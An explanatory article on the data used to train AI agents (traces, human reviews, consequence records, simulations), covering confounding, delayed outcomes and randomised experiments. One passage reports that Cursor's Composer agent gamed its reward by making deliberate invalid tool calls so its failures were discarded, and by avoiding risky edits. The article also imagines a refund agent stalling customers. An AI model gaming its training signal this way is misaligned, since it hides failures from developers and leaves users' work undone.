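# Training AI systems on simulated data, human feedback, execution traces and records of consequences

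## Four kinds of training data

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data rather than from hand-written rules. For a chatbot, most of that data is text that people wrote for other purposes. An AI agent, which takes a series of actions such as tool calls or replies to finish a task, also needs data about actions and their results. Its developers can log what the agent did (execution traces), ask people to judge the work (human reviews), or record what happened afterwards (consequence records). They can also produce simulated data by letting the agent practise on a simulator, a program or model that stands in for the real environment, user or reviewer. These four kinds of data differ in how firmly they tie training to the facts (grounding) and in which situations they include (coverage).

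### How training changes an agent

An agent's policy is the rule that picks its next action from what it has seen so far. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy as a function that takes the history of observations, actions and rewards and returns a probability for each possible action. In a language-model agent, the policy is in practice the model itself, and its actions are mostly text. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one full run of the agent. A support agent's trajectory alternates between the customer's messages, the agent's tool calls, the results of those calls and the agent's replies.

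Supervised fine-tuning is further training of a model to reproduce given example outputs. The training program gives the model the first part of an example and adjusts the model's parameters to make the example's next step more probable. This procedure does not check whether the example is good, because somebody has to judge that earlier, when picking the examples.

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial: it acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to take actions that led to higher rewards. Formally, the aim is to raise the expected sum of rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less. The reward can come from a test, a person, another model or a later event.

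Developers often use the two methods in sequence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by humans or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning on reward signals from various sources. Zhao, Wang and colleagues did the same for support agents at the Chinese company Meituan in *MUA-RL* (2025). They fine-tuned models on about 2,000 synthesized trajectories, then ran reinforcement learning on 165 retail and airline tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing the customer. The agent attempted each task eight times and earned a reward of 1 for completing it and 0 otherwise. The algorithm subtracts the mean of the eight rewards from each one and divides the result by their standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success counts for +1.73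 and each failure for −0.58, and training pushes the policy towards the two successful attempts. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the comparison gives no signal.

### One refund and its records

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent that handles refunds. A customer writes that a $60 lamp arrived with a cracked shade. The agent looks up the order, checks the delivery date against the returns policy and refunds $20.

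An **execution trace** is a log of the steps a system or program took, with the inputs, outputs and states at each step. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) uses a typical format, which records each event's place in the sequence, its type, the agent's reasoning, the input to the tool and the tool's output. In the lamp case, the trace would contain the order number, the database row that came back and the refund of $20, but no indication of whether $20 was right. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *RSIBench-Data* that trajectories show an agent's failures in detail but are only evidence about its behaviour and cannot directly improve it. Someone or something has to select, correct or score them first.

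A **human review** is a person's rating, comparison, correction or label of a system's output or trajectory. In the example, a supervisor reads the conversation and gives it 2 out of 5 because the agent never asked for a photograph. A review can also take forms other than a score. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 40 support workers at Airbnb annotated more than 5,000 live cases. They chose between two suggested replies, recorded whether they adopted one and why, rated the help articles behind the suggestion and flagged any article that was missing.

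A **consequence record** links an action that a system took in real use to what someone later observed. The shop links the $20 refund to what the customer does over the next 30 days, such as ordering again or disputing the charge with the card company. The refund is in the agent's log and the customer's later conduct is in the shop's order and payment files, and the shop cannot complete the record until the 30 days are up. Even if a dispute comes after the refund, the record alone does not establish that the small refund caused it.

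**Simulated data** is training data whose events happened in a simulator rather than in real use. The shop has a language model play the customer in thousands of conversations, each with an invented order and an invented grievance. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely similar retail test with 500 made-up users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, in which a language model plays the customer from an instruction that the agent cannot see. One customer, "Mei Davis", wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent earns a reward of 1 only if the bottle's return is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent that processes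 the return without the customer's explicit consent breaks the store's policy but can still score 1. The Meituan team took its 165 tasks from this benchmark and dropped the condition about what the agent must tell the customer, because the team found that it interfered with learning to use the tools.

### Two questions that sort the data

Did the event occur in real use? And who or what supplied the verdict, the judgement of whether the action was a good one? For the refund agent the answers are these:

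| Kind of data | In the refund example | Did the event occur in real use? | Who or what supplied the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution trace | Database lookups and the refund | Yes | Nobody yet |
| Human review | The supervisor's score | Yes | A person |
| Consequence record | New order or disputed charge within 30 days | Yes | Later events |
| Simulated data | Conversations with a model as customer | No | A rule, a model or a person |

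Using later events as verdicts also involves some human judgement. A disputed charge, for example, counts against a refund only once the shop has decided that disputes should.

The four-way division is a working classification, and its categories overlap. Where an event came from and where the verdict on it came from are independent questions, so one record can carry more than one label. A simulated conversation leaves an execution trace like any other run. If the supervisor scores the conversation, the result is a human review of a simulated event. When several labels fit, stating both sources is more informative than arguing about the name.

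### Borderline cases

When a coding agent writes a patch, a unit test (a short program that checks one piece of behaviour) can run it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of a computing environment) and return pass or fail. The code really runs, but nobody is using the software and the verdict comes from a program, so the log is best described as an execution trace with a programmed verdict. It is simulated data to the extent that the sandbox contains stand-ins, such as a fake payment service.

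The verdict also covers only the requirements that someone wrote into the test. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-ran the recorded code of 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in imitation apps. In four cases, the printed outputs and the test verdict matched the original run, but the contents of the phone app's database did not. The test worked correctly, since it checks only the task's requirements and these did not cover the database rows that differed.

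If the shop asks a language model to score refund conversations in place of the supervisor, the result is a simulated review of real conversations, which is not human review by the definition above. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) makes this substitution explicit by giving, after the conversation, the same survey about the agent's performance to either a human or a model playing the user.

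Mixtures of these kinds of data are common. At Airbnb, people supply the labels, but a language model helps decide which examples are used for training. Its filter removed 14.3% of the examples meant for the search models and 34.5% of those meant for the model that writes replies. Jaglan and Barnes (2025), in *Continual Learning, Not Training*, store the state, action and outcome of each step together with advice from a teacher model and scores from model judges, so a single entry combines an execution trace with simulated review.

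A user's thumbs-up counts as human review because it comes from a person in real use, but it is also an event that followed the reply, as the new order followed the refund. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, lists both kinds of signal together: thumbs up or down, whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. The signals are also correlated. Among new users of Meta's chatbot, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of heart reactions on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

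Human feedback is probably best distinguished from records of consequences by whether the person intended to pass judgement. Pressing thumbs-up is feedback, while opening the app again the next morning belongs in a consequence record. Users who give feedback are still a different group from supervisors. Han and colleagues contrast users with expert annotators who follow written guidelines, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a figure of only 1–3% of users giving explicit feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI nevertheless used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an additional reward in training.

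Replayed logs are harder to classify because their category depends on how the developer uses them. A log that someone only reads or mines for examples is still an execution trace. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used logs from Yahoo's front page to estimate how well other ways of choosing articles would do, and explicitly presented this method as an alternative to building a simulator.

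When a new policy acts inside a log, the recorded events may no longer fit what it does. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving policy in recorded traffic. The policy steers one car, and every other road user follows its recorded path regardless of what that car does. Those movements did happen, but around a different driver. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduced the driving benchmark nuPlan, calls such road users "non-reactive log-replay agents" and warns that the simulation quickly diverges once the car does something that is not in the log. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested replay in 2,636 scenarios in which the car leaves its recorded path in a way that puts pressure on the surrounding traffic. When the other vehicles simply replayed their recorded paths, there was at least one collision with the car in 83% of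 the scenarios.

No such collisions took place on the road. A replayed log is therefore a trace until the new policy departs from the old one and simulated data after that, though the boundary is unclear while the departure is small. Canevaro and colleagues build a similar boundary into training by ending an episode with a penalty when the car strays too far from the recorded path, since the recording is a valid reference only near that path. The same applies to a refund conversation. The customer's recorded "yes, it was like that in the box" answers a question about the lamp. If a new version of the agent asks for a photograph instead, the recorded reply doesn't answer that request.

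Even an exact repetition of the recorded actions can produce different results. Using the settings declared for the original runs, Liu and Lu reproduced the outputs, database changes and verdict in 42 of their 71 cases. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, the count rose to 68.

A single number in a weather reanalysis mixes real and simulated data. The *Fact sheet* from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) defines reanalysis data as a blend of observations with past short-range forecasts rerun with a modern forecasting model. The model fills the gaps between stations, satellites and balloons to produce a complete map of past weather. According to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026), most of the AI weather models now available were trained on ERA5, the centre's current dataset.

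*ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues) gives an example of how far the blend can be from the measurement. When Storm Egon crossed the Channel in January 2017, the highest observed gust was 40.6 metres per second. ERA5 has 32.7, and its successor ERA6 has 38.7. The storm occurred, but the figure in the dataset comes partly from a simulator, and a better simulator gives a different figure. Whether the event occurred in real use is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on how many observations went in. The question about the verdict hardly applies, since there is no agent's action to judge.

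### Experiments in the world and in a simulator

In a controlled experiment, the experimenter sets the action so that differences in outcome can be attributed to it. The shop could randomly choose half of the customers with damaged goods to refund at once, and ask the other half for a photograph first. This produces ordinary consequence records, so experiments are a way of producing data rather than a fifth kind of data. Because chance decides who gets which treatment, rather than the agent's reading of the case, the experiment guards against confounding, in which some other difference between the groups causes the difference in outcome.

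Experiments can also yield the other kinds of data. In an A/B test, a company gives different groups of users different versions of a product. When OpenAI tests a candidate model on a small number of users, it collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it gets both human reviews and records of consequences. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* experiments on an agent, running it on the same task once with an added "skill" and once without. This produces two execution traces to compare, although some differences between them may be due to chance.

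The experimenter can also set the action inside a simulator. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, call this a "Simulated Randomized Controlled Trial". A language model receives an Amazon customer's profile and a description of a banner, then decides whether the customer would click. They compared such trials with 67 past marketing tests, using 1,000 simulated customers in each, all modelled on real participants. The simulator can answer for the same person repeatedly, so each simulated customer saw both banners and gave a pair of outcomes that a real test cannot provide.

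In *SimGym*, Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues (2026) built a partly real version at Shopify. They derive profiles for simulated buyers from an online shop's click data and send the buyers through two designs of the live storefront in an ordinary browser. The pages and products are real, but whatever the simulated buyers put in the cart is simulated data.

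## Consequence records

A usable consequence record has four parts: the situation in which the agent acted, the action it took, the outcome someone later observed, and the time between the action and the outcome. For the cracked lamp, the situation is everything the agent could see when it decided, such as the customer's message, the order and the returns policy. The action is the $20 refund, and the outcome might be a disputed charge on day 19. The shop has to store the situation as it stood when the agent decided. If it rebuilds the situation later from its current database, the order may already carry a note about the dispute, and a model trained on the record would learn to predict the dispute from that note.

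Existing systems use much the same format. *Agentic Router* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that types commands into network switches. Each record holds the context, the command, the device's response and a score of 1 or 0 from a checking program. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains forecasting agents and also stores two times, the time of the forecast and the scheduled time for looking up the answer. Without these times, a record is hard to interpret, because "no dispute" means much more after sixty days than after two.

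### Rewards and prediction targets

One way to train on such records is to turn the outcome into a reward. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, did this for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simple example in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Suppose a suggestion is worth showing if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, which is positive only when p is above 25%.

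The production reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. On the same traffic, users would accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the gain came from having fewer suggestions to dismiss.

When the action is a forecast, developers usually base the reward on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) uses one minus this score as the reward. A forecast of 70% earns 0.91 if the event occurs and 0.51 if it does not. If the event has a 70% chance, that forecast earns 0.79 on average, while a forecast of 100% earns only 0.70. Statisticians call this rule strictly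 proper because truthful probabilities always earn the most on average.

The other way is to train a model to predict the outcome. The shop's model estimates the chance of a dispute from the situation and the size of the refund, and the agent consults it before deciding. Bad outcomes are as useful as good ones for training this model, because a refund that led to a dispute is a correct example of what can follow such a refund.

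### Late outcomes and early proxies

FutureWorld handles delayed outcomes on a daily schedule. At 20:00 each day the agent researches questions that should resolve the next day, and the system stores the agent's searches and forecasts. At 20:30 the next day the system looks up the answers, fills in the rewards and updates the model. Over five days of observation, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time. Han and colleagues drop these questions from training, which they acknowledge wastes computation and possibly useful signals. Dropping them may also skew the data, since questions with postponed events or slow sources are probably not a random sample.

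Delay also makes the data stale. Cursor's method for Tab needs suggestions from the current version of the model, because an update calculated from an older version's behaviour doesn't reliably improve the current one. Cursor therefore releases a new version and collects its data within 1.5 to 2 hours. A refund agent with a 30-day window would learn from decisions made by a version at least a month old. Staleness is less of a problem for prediction targets, because a record of what followed a $20 refund stays accurate whichever version issued it, at least while customers behave the same way.

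The shop still has to choose the window. Suppose that 4% of partial refunds end in a dispute and that three quarters of those disputes come within 30 days. With a 30-day window, the shop would record a dispute rate of 3% and count the remaining 1% as satisfied customers. A 90-day window would catch most of the remaining disputes, but the shop would learn of a bad change to its agent two months later than with a 30-day window, and a customer's behaviour over 90 days has many causes besides one lamp order. If customers who were promised a replacement wait longer before they complain, a short window also makes such promises look better than refunds.

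An early proxy is a quicker or more frequent event that stands in for the outcome of interest. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used clicks as a proxy for purchases when training AdLlama, a language model that rewrites advertisers' texts. Purchases are the real goal, but they are so rare that the purchase rate is much noisier than the click rate, and this was a bigger problem than delay. The researchers took past ads that differed only in wording and marked the version with the higher click rate as preferred. They trained a reward model on these pairs to score any text, then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama to write texts that score higher.

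In a ten-week A/B test in early 2024 with 34,849 US advertisers, those given AdLlama had a click rate 6.7% higher than those given a model trained to imitate curated ads (roughly 3.3% of views instead of 3.1%). The standard error in the paper implies a 95% confidence interval for the increase of under 1% to about 13%. This large randomised test of a deployed system supports learning from past outcomes, but it measured clicks, the same proxy that had supplied the reward, so it doesn't show whether the advertisers sold more.

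### Outcomes that people do not value

An outcome can be recorded promptly and correctly and still be a poor guide. For example, a customer may buy from a shop again because no other shop stocks the spare part, even if the shop handled a refund badly. An agent that pays every claim in full would probably increase repeat purchases, but it would also teach some customers to make false claims. Counting disputed charges can also mislead, because a dissatisfied customer who is too tired to argue is counted as satisfied. Training on either measure makes the agent better at improving that measure, which benefits the shop only to the extent that the measure tracks what the shop and its customers want.

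Jiang and colleagues raise a similar concern about using clicks as a reward. Ads that perform well may be less creative, and the reward does not measure whether the model keeps to the tone an advertiser asked for. They suggest training on several objectives at once, though this would help only with goals that someone has thought to measure.

### One outcome for many actions

The lamp conversation contains perhaps a dozen actions and ends in one dispute. The simplest solution is to give every action the same reward, which penalizes the agent's correct check of the delivery date as much as the stingy refund. Such errors tend to average out over many conversations, because the check also occurs in conversations that end well, but the shop needs many records for that.

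Forecasting has a similar problem. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent forecast the same event on several dates before it resolved, and scored each forecast separately against the final result. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks, and training on several dates consistently beat training on one. But chance in an event's result affects the scores of all its forecasts, so the data contains only 1,028 independent results. In one variant, the agent also carries a notebook from date to date. A good note written in March may improve the forecast in May, but training doesn't credit the March action for the improvement. Ye and colleagues leave that to future work.

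Because luck affects outcomes, a single outcome is weak evidence of how well the agent reasoned. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding one realised outcome can produce reasoning that merely rationalises it. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, examined 150 runs on 30 live questions from Polymarket, a betting market on world events. Runs with reasoning errors predicted the right result about as often as runs without them.

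Chai's team therefore left outcomes out of training. Instead, a language model scored each stretch of the agent's research for its searches, evidence, inference, probabilities and notes, without knowing how the event turned out. On 126 resolved Polymarket questions, training on these scores lowered the agent's Brier score (lower is better) from 0.162 to 0.147. This was the best result among the agents tested, though the human reference scored 0.134. The main comparison doesn't include an otherwise identical model trained on outcomes, so it is hard to say which training signal works better. Still, it seems that a forecaster can improve without waiting for events to resolve.

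### Actions with no recorded outcome

A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Its repayment records cover only the people it approved, so a model trained on them has little data on the kind of applicant the bank used to refuse. Collecting more records under the same lending rule does not supply the missing data. The refund agent has the same problem in every conversation, because the shop sees what happened after a $20 refund but never what would have happened if the same customer had received $60. Other customers did receive full refunds, but the agent had reasons for paying them more, so the comparison is confounded.

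An agent can also exploit missing outcomes, as Cursor found with its coding agent, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours that collects billions of tokens (small units of text) from user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so changes this small are difficult to judge.

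Composer twice learned to exploit a gap in the records. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, so that those failures didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward came from its edits and it could not be penalized for code it did not write. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

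A refund agent could easily develop the same problem. If the shop trains it only on conversations that end in a decision, the agent isn't penalized for asking for more photographs until the customer gives up. To prevent this, the shop would have to record abandoned conversations as outcomes too.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in production than in a simulator, because real users notice when their work doesn't get done. That seems right for Composer, whose users respond within an hour. The argument is less convincing for outcomes that take months, or for people like the refused borrower, who do not appear in the data again.

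### Forecasting on resolved questions

Forecasting mostly avoids the problem of missing outcomes. A forecast about an election, for example, does not normally change who wins, so developers can use the result to score any probability the forecaster might have given. They can also avoid waiting for outcomes by training on questions that have already resolved and hiding everything published after a cutoff date. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of training improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error, the gap between the probabilities it assigns and how often the events occur.

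The way rewards are scaled can affect how extreme a model's forecasts become. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model on 10,000 Polymarket questions. They first used the algorithm that Meituan used for its support agents, which divides rewards by their standard deviation. Of the resulting forecasts, 39.3% were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, 7.9% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%.

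For example, suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and two attempts forecast 90% and 99%. The 99% forecast scores better by 0.0099 if the event happens and worse by 0.1701 if it does not. On average, the 90% forecast scores better, as it should. After division by the standard deviation, however, the better of two attempts always gets +1 and the worse gets −1. The 99% forecast then gets +1 nine times out of ten, so training pushes the model towards overconfidence. Ye and colleagues prove that with several possible outcomes the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes.

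The best version from 2025, trained without the division and with 100,000 automatically generated questions added, reached a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 later questions. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202, and the market price scored 0.151.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that training an open model on about 10,000 questions raised its forecasting score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally ahead of the leading general models in the comparison. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. But the training questions ran until December 2025 and the test questions came from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025, so the model may have picked up hints about the test period.

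In both of these projects the background research was fixed before training began. Afifi's team instead let the agent search for itself during training, on 2,113 resolved questions, with three layers of filters to keep out later information. On 265 later questions it had a Brier score of 0.254, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would have earned, and the betting crowd scored 0.189, though Afifi and colleagues present the result as beating the frontier. The more solid gains were in calibration error, which fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and in how often the agent submitted an answer, which rose from 79% of the time to almost always.

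The agents in that comparison could not see market prices. When they could see them, they all scored close to the crowd. FutureWorld does not block access to prediction markets. Its three small models improved over eight days of training on live questions, but some of that improvement may come from learning to look up market prices.

### Learning from failed attempts

Most agents' actions change what happens next, as the refund agent's do. To find out what another action would have done, someone has to try it. The network agent in *Agentic Router* does this after failures. A language model proposes five commands, and a small predictor estimates the consequence of each. The agent runs the command with the best balance of expected progress and risk, and a program checks the result. If the command fails, the agent may run the others in order until one works. These extra runs are used only for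 training and don't count as successes. After each request, the predictor is adjusted to bring its predictions closer to the consequences the device returned.

The extra runs help distinguish failures of proposal from failures of ranking. The chance that the agent's first choice works is the chance that at least one of the five commands works, multiplied by the chance that the agent ranks a working command first when there is one. If no command works, the agent needs better proposals, which it gets from a memory of past lessons. If the first choice fails but a lower-ranked command works, the predictor needs correcting.

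Chen and colleagues tested the agent on a fixed sequence of 140 requests. The full system had the highest first-choice success with all three sizes of proposal model, and each of the two forms of learning helped on its own, though the test was short. The method also has limits. A failed command may alter the device before the next one runs, and when the first choice works, the agent learns nothing about the other four. Some commands are also too dangerous to try just to record what happens, such as one that resets every connection when only one needs repair.

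In *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to robot hands. Their models predict the robot's next actions and the video of what will follow. When an attempt fails in a simulator, the system returns to successive moments of the run and tries up to ten new continuations from each. It looks for the last moment from which some continuation still succeeds, and keeps a successful and a failed continuation from there. On physical robots, people choose the moment and restore the scene by hand.

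The model then learns to predict the video of both continuations, each labelled as a success or failure, but it learns to imitate only the actions in the successful one. The failed attempt therefore shows the model what happens when a grip slips, without training it to imitate the slip. When the task stalls during use, a separate estimate of progress steers the robot towards the actions the model associates with success.

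Across five simulated tasks, the method raised one model's average success from 64.5% to 81.2%, compared with 70.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuning also used video of failures, so including failures can't by itself explain the method's advantage, which may come from the matched pairs or the steering. On a second model, the method raised success only from 80.7% to 82.3%, though three other methods made that model worse.

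To isolate the effect of failures, Zhan and colleagues added the data in stages on two tasks. The success rate was 86.7% on the first task and 72.0% on the second with successful actions alone, 88.7% and 74.0% with video of successes added, and 90.7% and 77.3% with video of failures as well. Each figure comes from 150 trials, so the gain after adding failures was three successes on the first task and five on the second, which could be chance. The error in predicting unseen video also fell, by 33% and 18% once both kinds of video were included, and this is better evidence than the success rates.

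The physical test used two robot hands and four objects, with nine positions for each pairing of hand and object and ten trials per position. After two rounds of learning, overall success rose from 20.6% to 28.9%. The whole gain came from the 29 positions where the robot had succeeded at least once at the start. Success in those positions rose from 51.0% to 71.7%, while in the other 43 it stayed at zero. The robot probably had no successful continuations there to compare with its failures, much as the bank has no repayment records for the people it refused.

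## Controlled experiments

Unlike the bank, a shop that refunds some customers and not others has outcomes for both actions. It can still draw the wrong conclusion from them, because its agent chose who got a refund.

### How a log can mislead

Suppose 1,000 customers complain, of whom 500 are angry and 500 calm. The agent tends to placate angry people, so it refunds 400 of them and only 100 of the calm ones. Some months later the shop counts how many in each group are still customers:

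| | Stayed, with refund | Stayed, without refund |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 200 of 400 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Calm | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| All | 290 of 500 (58%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

Refunds raised retention by 20 percentage points among angry customers and by 10 among calm ones, but a model trained on the bottom row would learn that refunds drive customers away. Retention is lower in total for refunded customers because four fifths of them were angry, and angry customers leave more often whatever the shop does. Mood is a confounder because it affects both the action and the outcome. Collecting more data under the same rule would give the same 58% and 70%, with a smaller margin of error.

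If refunds had been assigned at random, both groups would have been about half angry and half calm. Retention would have been 70% with a refund (the average of 50% and 90%) and 55% without (the average of 30% and 80%), a gain of 15 points.

The shop could also get this figure from its existing log by comparing customers in the same mood and averaging the two differences, but only if it had recorded mood and mood was the only confounder. An agent that reads free text may react to wording that nobody recorded.

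### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of this kind. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One system, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

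In the data, asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that sent them home because of the rule would have taken away the care that kept their death rate low.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. The researchers knew how to correct the asthma error in them, but chose logistic regression, a simpler method, because nobody could inspect the networks for similar errors. The networks probably did contain others. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on data from the project, it also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. They suspect that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. A later conference abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications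 Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease to the list.

Whether such a model is wrong depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the original pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to guide treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under their usual care, while a doctor wants to know what would happen if that care changed. Similarly, the shop can use its log to forecast how many customers will leave next month under the current agent, but not to decide whom to refund.

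### Randomising actions and logging the odds

The direct remedy is to randomize some of the agent's decisions. The agent can take its usual action in most cases and a random one in the rest, as long as it records the probability with which it picked each action.

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes a general service built by Microsoft that runs a loop of four steps: explore, log, learn and deploy. In two live deployments that recommended content, clicks rose by 25–30%. The paper identifies incorrect data collection as a common fault in such systems. For example, a log without the right probabilities is of little use for learning.

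To estimate how a new policy would do, the shop reweights its logged records. Each record's weight is the probability of the logged action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the old agent gave a full refund with a probability of 10% and the new one would do so with a probability of 50%, each record of a full refund counts five times (0.5 ÷ 0.1).

In the refund table, the agent had an 80% probability of refunding an angry customer and a 20% probability of refunding a calm one. To estimate retention if everyone got a refund, the shop counts each refunded angry customer 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times and each refunded calm one 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 times. The weighted number who stayed is 1.25 × 200 + 5 × 90 = 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. The same calculation for customers without a refund gives 55%, so the shop recovers the refund's 15-point effect on retention without an experiment.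 It doesn't need a record of each customer's mood, as long as the logged probabilities are the ones the agent used.

Reweighting makes estimates noisier. The 100 calm customers who received refunds carry half of the total weight, and by a standard formula the 500 refunded customers give only about as much precision as 320 equally weighted ones. If the logged probability were 1% instead of 10%, a record would count 50 times, and a few lucky cases could decide the result. If the old policy never took an action in some situation, there are no records of it to reweight. For example, if doctors had sent every asthmatic patient to intensive care, no weighting could have shown what happens to such patients at home.

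Weights are not always necessary. A model that receives both mood and action as inputs would learn the four percentages in the table, and how often each combination occurs would affect only the precision of those estimates. A model without access to mood would learn 58% and 70%. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, tested this with small language models that choose from a list of options. The logging policy gave 90% of the probability to the starting model's own preferences and spread the other 10% evenly, so with ten options each had at least a 1% chance. Reweighting did not improve the results. But Yuan simulated the feedback from datasets with known answers, so no hidden factor could influence both the choice and the outcome. In real logs, where such factors can exist, omitting the weights may do more harm.

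The random choices were still useful. In Yuan's main log, 1,514 of the 2,593 wrong answers were options other than the starting model's top choice, and the log would contain none of these if the model had always picked its top choice. Accuracy on banking questions was 2.6 points higher after training on both right and wrong answers than after training on the right answers alone.

### A live test at LinkedIn

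Advertisers often show messages to the people most likely to respond, many of whom would have bought the product anyway. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at LinkedIn that instead estimates how much difference a message would make to each member, and sends nothing when the estimate is negative.

The system learns from logs of past campaigns. This is valid only if everyone had some chance of being shown a message and some chance of not being shown one, and if nothing missing from the data affects both the targeting and the purchase. The system helps meet the first condition by drawing an estimate for each decision at random from a range that reflects its uncertainty, so it sometimes chooses options it knows little about. Whether the second condition holds is a matter of judgement, because it can't be checked from the log.

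Wei and colleagues therefore ran an eight-week experiment that randomly assigned half of the members to the new system and half to the old one. The main measure of long-term value was 7.20% higher with the new system (95% confidence interval 0.31% to 14.09%). The gain is probably real but could be very small. Because the experiment compared two complete systems, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from estimating effects and how much came from other changes, such as the new way of allocating the budget.

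Random assignment didn't prevent mistakes in running the test. In an early trial, the new system delivered fewer messages than the old one, so the difference in total bookings reflected both how well each system chose people and how many it reached. LinkedIn also found that members could move between groups when an exclusion list depended on their current activity, and that a reused audience definition could pass the new system's decisions on to the control group. Wei and colleagues matched delivery and cost between the groups, kept each audience fixed during the test and traced where every audience definition came from.

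### Several actions from one saved state

Randomisation makes two groups of customers alike on average. In a sandbox or simulator, an experimenter can test two actions from the same state by saving the state, trying one action, restoring the state and trying the other. Zhan and colleagues trained robot hands on pairs of continuations made this way.

A coding agent can change one repository (a project's store of code) and pass all of that repository's tests while breaking a service elsewhere that depends on it. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict a change's "blast set", the components that the change will break.

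An ordinary log records only one action for each state. If renaming a database column broke three services on Monday and moving a web address broke none on Tuesday, the difference may be due to the changes or to the condition of the system on those days. Su and colleagues have an explorer propose several changes for the same state: the one it prefers, a plausible alternative, a risky one, a subtly wrong one and a recovery. The environment restores the state before each change, executes the change and records what breaks. The records therefore give the difference in the number of components that any two changes break from the same state.

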